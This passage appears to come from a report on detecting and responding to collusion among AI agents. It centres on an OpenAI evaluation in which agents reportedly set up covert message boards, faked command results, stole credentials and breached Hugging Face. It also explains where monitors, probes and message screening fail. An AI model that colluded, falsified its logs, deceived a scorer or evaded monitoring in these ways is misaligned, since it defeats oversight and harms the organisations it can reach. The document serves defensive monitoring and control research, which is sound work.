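Agents may also falsify the record. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they studied, in which an agent faked the result of a command. Some agents replaced part of the system that ran their commands, so a transcript could show one command while a different one ran. The transcripts still showed the agents setting this up, and the investigators found only small, obvious tests of it. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both accounts can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received.

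On 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets belonging to OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An operator should therefore keep the record where agents can't write to it, and keep the monitoring system's credentials away from any service the agents use. Comparing an agent's transcript with the service's own log would reveal some faked commands.

### Telling harmful changes from ordinary ones

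Suppose a company makes 2,000 changes a week to its agents' tools and permissions, and two of them are harmful. A detector catches 90% of harmful changes and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It raises

2 × 0.9 + 1,998 × 0.05 = 1.8 + 99.9 ≈ 102 alarms a week.

Fewer than two of these alarms are real. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to investigate, the staff spend about 25 hours a week on them, almost all of it on harmless changes. They will probably start to dismiss alarms quickly, much as the paid testers of Claude Code became less likely to refuse a dangerous command after seeing many requests.

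| Harmless changes flagged | False alarms a week | Real alarms a week | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.9 | 1.8 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 20.0 | 1.8 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 47% |

Harmful changes are so rare that catching the last 10% of them would add only 0.2 real alarms a week. Reducing false positives helps far more.

The operator could require a second detector to agree before anyone investigates. If the second detector had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, the pair would raise about 6.6 alarms a week, 1.6 of them real, but would miss 19% of harmful changes, compared with 10% for one detector. Assuming independence is also optimistic, since an unusual but harmless change, such as a new kind of tool, might set off both.

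Checking the same agents repeatedly causes a further problem. A test with a 5% false-positive rate, run once a week on a group of honest agents, has a 1 − 0.95⁵² = 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, describe a solution from sequential statistics. The monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each observation, it multiplies the score by

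(probability of the observation if the agents collude) / (probability of the observation if they do not).

The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 1/α, which is 100 for α = 1%. If the agents are honest, the score's expected value stays at 1, and Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the score ever reaches 100 to 1%, however long the monitor runs.

This protection delays the alarm. If every observation is three times as likely under collusion, the score reaches 81 after four observations and 243 after five, so the alarm comes at the fifth. That takes less than an hour with one observation every ten minutes, but about a month with a weekly review. The guarantee holds only if the operator knows how probable each observation is among honest agents, which is difficult when their tasks keep changing. It also applies to only one group at a time, so an operator who monitors 2,000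 honest groups at α = 1% should expect up to 20 of them to trigger a false alarm eventually.

### Signs of coordination in messages and actions

When agents start to coordinate, their messages may reveal it before their actions do. When Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel without instructing them to misuse it, the graders' collusion score rose by an average of 0.51 on a 0-to-5 scale (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage over its teammates rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero.

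The models whose messages looked most collusive did not gain the largest advantage. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the two measures was −0.24, which could easily be chance. So although messages give an earlier signal than actions, they predict those actions only weakly.

GPT-4.1-mini had shown a large advantage earlier, and it did so again in a follow-up with 50 pairs of runs, where the gain averaged 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). The researchers treat this finding as exploratory because they chose the model for its earlier result.

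The advantage measure itself can't give an early warning. It starts from each agent's regret, which is the extra reward the agent could have gained by changing only its own choice. Then

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition.

If the coalition's members each missed 1 point and the others each missed 4, the advantage is 3. An operator can calculate this only after the agents have acted, and only with a reward for each agent. The experiments also assume that the auditor knows who belongs to the coalition. Without that knowledge, an operator at the purchasing company, which has 12 agents, would have to check 2¹² − 12 − 1 = 4,083 possible groups of two or more. If each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the operator could expect about 41 false alarms. With 1,200 agents, there are 719,400 possible pairs alone.

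An operator can reduce the number of groups to check by looking for dense clusters, which are groups of agents that exchange many messages with each other. The purchasing company's three cells are dense by design, so the operator should count only exchanges between forbidden pairs. On a shared service, the operator also needs a record of reads, because a log of writes alone connects each agent only to the service and shows no clusters.

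The wording of messages can also help detect erosion. On the main OpenAI board, agents began their folder names with "zz" so that they would appear first in reverse alphabetical order. They also used labels such as HELP, ASK and ANSWER, which real packages would be unlikely to have in common. An operator could have searched for names that many agents wrote in the same unusual format. That search would detect a board once several agents had adopted the format, but probably not the first message.

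Agents may also hide their approaches to potential partners in normal work. Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Else Is In?* that some models can identify willing partners through ordinary-looking public messages that monitors often fail to flag.

### Looking inside the models

If messages can look innocent, an operator might examine the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes while it reads and writes. Rose and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that are trained to recognise a pattern in those numbers, on four open-weight models. They used simulated committees in which some agents had instructions to collude, then combined the agents' probe scores to judge the whole group.

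The AUROC measures a detector's performance as the chance that it scores a randomly chosen colluding case above a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On a blackjack task the probes had not seen in training, where agents secretly signalled card counts through their public behaviour, the best method for each model reached 0.99 to 1.00. Language models that read the transcripts could not tell colluding cases from honest ones unless they had seen examples of the signalling code.

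Those agents were instructed to collude, but agents on an eroded graph may develop their own aim. So Rose and colleagues also tested environments from other researchers, where agents colluded without being instructed to. In one environment, agents mentioned the coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a person reading the transcripts would have missed nearly all of it. The probes transferred only partly to these environments. No single way of combining the agents' scores worked best on every task, which makes it hard to choose one in advance.

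*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) argues that near-perfect scores like these partly reflect how researchers test the probes. In the main experiment, groups of three to eight agents discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted. Some agents received a private instruction to push the group towards the worse option. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction but refused it, to separate having the instruction from acting on it.

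Rose and colleagues' published probe design could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Another detector flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers. A probe trained with refusers as honest examples separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the model's input.

When a detector scores an episode also matters. A simple rule that checked only for votes for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. A detector tested after the vote may therefore succeed by detecting damage already done, which doesn't help an operator who wants to prevent it. Mohsin and Rahman recommend scoring before the vote and including every attempt, successful or not. Counting only successful attempts would leave out coalitions that formed but failed.

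Under these conditions, monitors that read public messages also do badly. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. The best monitor of public positions that the researchers could build caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

The activations seem to contain some information about the agents' decisions. In one experiment, every agent received the same invitation and was free to join or refuse. A probe trained on these choices distinguished joiners from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the researchers removed the invitation. It caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. If it monitored 2,000 groups a week, two of them colluding, it would raise about 21 alarms, of which on average 0.9 would be real.

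In another experiment, Mohsin and Rahman trained the collusive goal into the model, with no instruction in the prompt, and the probes reached 0.995. This setup is closer to OpenAI's research model, which may have learned from earlier boards during training. But Mohsin and Rahman implanted their goal deliberately, and they acknowledge that the probes may have picked up some other trace of that training.

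A probe that detects an instruction may be more useful to an operator guarding a communication graph than these results suggest. If P3 invites R2 to collude and R2 refuses, R2 has done nothing wrong, but the invitation proves that the link from P3 to R2 is in use. In 93% of cases, one of the researchers' monitors raised an alarm in the same round that the instruction arrived, at a 1% false-alarm rate. Nobody has shown that it would work as well on an invitation left in a package service. The false-alarm guarantee also failed when the researchers worded the prompts differently, although they describe a way to restore it.

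Probes require access to a model's activations, and companies that rent models through an online service usually don't have it. They have to rely on messages, logs and whatever monitoring the provider offers.

### Response time against recruitment time

The dates in the OpenAI case allow a rough comparison of how quickly the agents and the people responsible for them acted.

| From | To | Time between them |
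|---|---|---|
| An agent writes the first known file, 20 April | An agent leaves the first note for others, 12 May | 22 days |
| First note, 12 May | An internal team sees board activity, around 26 May | 14 days |
| First sighting, around 26 May | A monitoring tool raises an alert, 27 June | 32 days |
| Alert, 27 June | Agents start a new board, 8 July | 11 days |
| The rebuilt service comes online, 6 July | Agents start a new board, 8 July | 63 hours |
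| First message on the main board, 8 July | 53 agents have posted | 3 hours |
| Another alert, 19 July | Responders begin to stop the evaluation | 5.6 hours |

The best chance to prevent contact on the first board was in the 22 days before the first note. But late detection was not the main obstacle, because OpenAI had 43 days between the first sighting and the new board. The third premise failed twice, since staff saw the board in May and again in June and did not stop the agents.

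Agents moved much faster after the rebuild, and even 63 hours overstates how long they needed, because OpenAI did not resume its cyber evaluations until 7 July. The earliest runs in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined began at around 21:00 that day, and the first write to a new board came about 19 hours later, at 16:01 on 8 July.

That write may have been a test. The agent that started the main board at around 23:00 had learned about seven hours earlier, close to the time of OpenAI's entry, that it could create folders. An alarm at the first odd folder would have given responders about seven hours before the main board began. But a smaller board was active by about 17:00, so they may have had only an hour before some agents were in contact.

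On 19 July, 5.6 hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the evaluation. In that time, agents stole more credentials, took control of an underlying server and created another administrator account. With the same delay, a response to the first message on the main board would have begun only after more than 53 agents had joined.

OpenAI has since set faster targets. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. The most severe alerts page somebody at any hour, and if the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. If both targets are met, the pause would come about an hour after detection. About 18 agents would have posted by then, at the average rate of the main board's first three hours, so the coalition would already exist but be much smaller.

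Pausing by default should prevent a repeat of 27 June, because staff now need a reason to let a run continue. The rule works only if severe alerts are rare. If the detector with 102 alarms a week triggered it, and staff left a fifth of the alarms unresolved after 30 minutes, they would have to pause work about 20 times a week. OpenAI has not published its monitor's false-alarm rate. OpenAI is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

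### OpenAI's claim of a day's warning

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team "more than a day" before agents breached Hugging Face. The system uses models to examine the agents' written reasoning and actions. OpenAI had used such monitoring mainly for its internal coding agents, and has since expanded it to training and evaluation runs.

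The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their actions. The agent that started the main board wrote "Could communicate via cache names!" before it sent a message. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents that wanted to falsify their recorded commands showed little interest in hiding their reasoning. A monitor reading the agents' reasoning could have raised an alarm before the link carried any messages.

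However, OpenAI doesn't identify the activity that would have triggered the page or say when it occurred. The breach has two possible times, both on 11 July. Hugging Face's servers first returned internal files to an agent at 04:38, and agents first ran a command on them at 16:07.

| Start of the breach | One day earlier | Age of the main board by then | Warning needed to precede its first message |
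|---|---|---|---|
| First internal files, 04:38 on 11 July | 04:38 on 10 July | 30 hours | 54 hours |
| First command, 16:07 on 11 July | 16:07 on 10 July | 41 hours | 65 hours |

A page one day before the breach would therefore have come after the coalition formed. By the morning of 9 July, an agent with a large budget was already assigning work on ways to deceive the program that scored their tasks, a goal OpenAI had given none of them. A page would have preceded the main board only if it came more than two days before the breach. OpenAI's phrase "more than a day" allows for that, but it would probably have said "more than two days" if it could.

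The wording may refer to the posting of Hugging Face credentials on the board at 09:41 on 10 July, about 30 hours before the first command, but this is only a guess. If it is right, the monitor would have warned of the attack but not of the board.

A page on 10 July could still have been very valuable, because stopping the agents within an hour would probably have prevented the breach. Wijk and colleagues found that the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after the first files came back on 11 July. An established coalition can evidently turn to a new target within hours, so even a late warning is useful if it arrives before that happens.

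OpenAI made its claim after studying the incident and improving its ability to recognise this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would run the monitor on an incident its developers had not seen and count the false alarms on ordinary runs. The claim also assumes that the staff who are paged will stop the agents.

### What each alarm should trigger

Alarms about newly reachable forbidden pairs need a different response from alarms about behaviour. When the search finds that R2 could now reach P3, the result follows from the listed permissions, not from a guess about what either agent intends. Suppose 10 of the 2,000 weekly changes would open a forbidden pair. The search flags all 10, and each flag is correct because the pair would open, even if agents would only ever misuse two of them. The operator can also run the search before making the change, and so before any agent can use the link.

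The search misses places that nobody listed, and it ignores routes between agents that are already connected in some other way. Behavioural alarms can reveal such routes, but they come later and are often wrong. The table lists a proposed rule for each kind of alarm.

| Alarm | What the operator knows | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A proposed change would open a forbidden pair | The link does not exist yet | Hold the change until somebody redesigns it or amends the policy |
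| The search finds a forbidden pair already open | Agents could have used the link | Close it and check the logs for use since it opened |
| An agent makes an odd read or write | The agent may be testing a service, or its task may be unusual | Block that kind of operation for the agent and investigate within a fixed time |
| Agents in a forbidden pair exchange messages | Contact has happened, whatever its purpose | Pause the agents, copy the messages as evidence and remove them from the service |
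| An outcome suggests that agents have acted together | Harm may already have occurred | Stop the whole run and everything that shares a service with it |

The rule for a proposed change takes little staff time, because staff review 10 changes instead of 102 alarms. A mistaken hold delays only one request, and the rule requires no evidence of bad intent. If staff approve the change anyway, they should record which forbidden pairs they have accepted, so that the next search can distinguish those pairs from new ones.

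When an agent makes an odd read or write, blocking that operation is usually better than stopping the agent. If P3 creates a strangely named folder in the package service, the gateway can stop it from creating more folders while still letting it install packages. A false alarm then does little harm, so the operator can act on weaker evidence. Agents may respond by looking for another route, as they did on OpenAI's rebuilt service, so further odd operations from the same agent should count as stronger evidence.

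Decoys can make alarms for the first use of a forbidden route more reliable. The operator could leave a false audit plan where only an agent using such a route would find it. If no legitimate task needs the file, almost any attempt to open it is worth investigating. OpenAI is adding deception-based tripwires to its research systems. A decoy covers only its own location, and agents that recognise it may avoid it or warn others.

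Responders should pause the agents in a forbidden pair as soon as they find that the two have exchanged messages, even if it is unclear whether they have formed a coalition. The exchange already violates the policy, and the next reply may complete an agreement. Pausing the agents also gives staff time to read the messages. Agents that resume should start with cleared memory, because their old memories still contain the route they used to communicate.

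If two agents that the search reported as separated make contact, it also means that the list of places is incomplete. The operator should find the missing place before letting any agent resume.
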